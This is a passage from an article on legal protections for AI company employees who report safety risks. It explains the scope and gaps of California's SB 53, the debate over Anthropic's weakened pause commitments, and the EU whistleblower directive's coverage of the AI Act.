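California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, has a similar gap. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

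The special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who trained models, probably would not have. Other employees have to rely on California's general protections for people who report lawbreaking. The special protection also covers only reports to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company, not a post on X or an essay in The Atlantic.

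Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, an employee can report a broken promise as a violation, but not a missed goal that the company never promised to meet. Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to restore the commitments to pause development that it weakened in the February 2026 version of its policy. GovAI argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. Both could be right, but weaker promises give employees less protection.

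The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the person must be reporting a breach of EU law, and releasing a model that a colleague considers too risky may be legal. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco whose American manager dismissed her.
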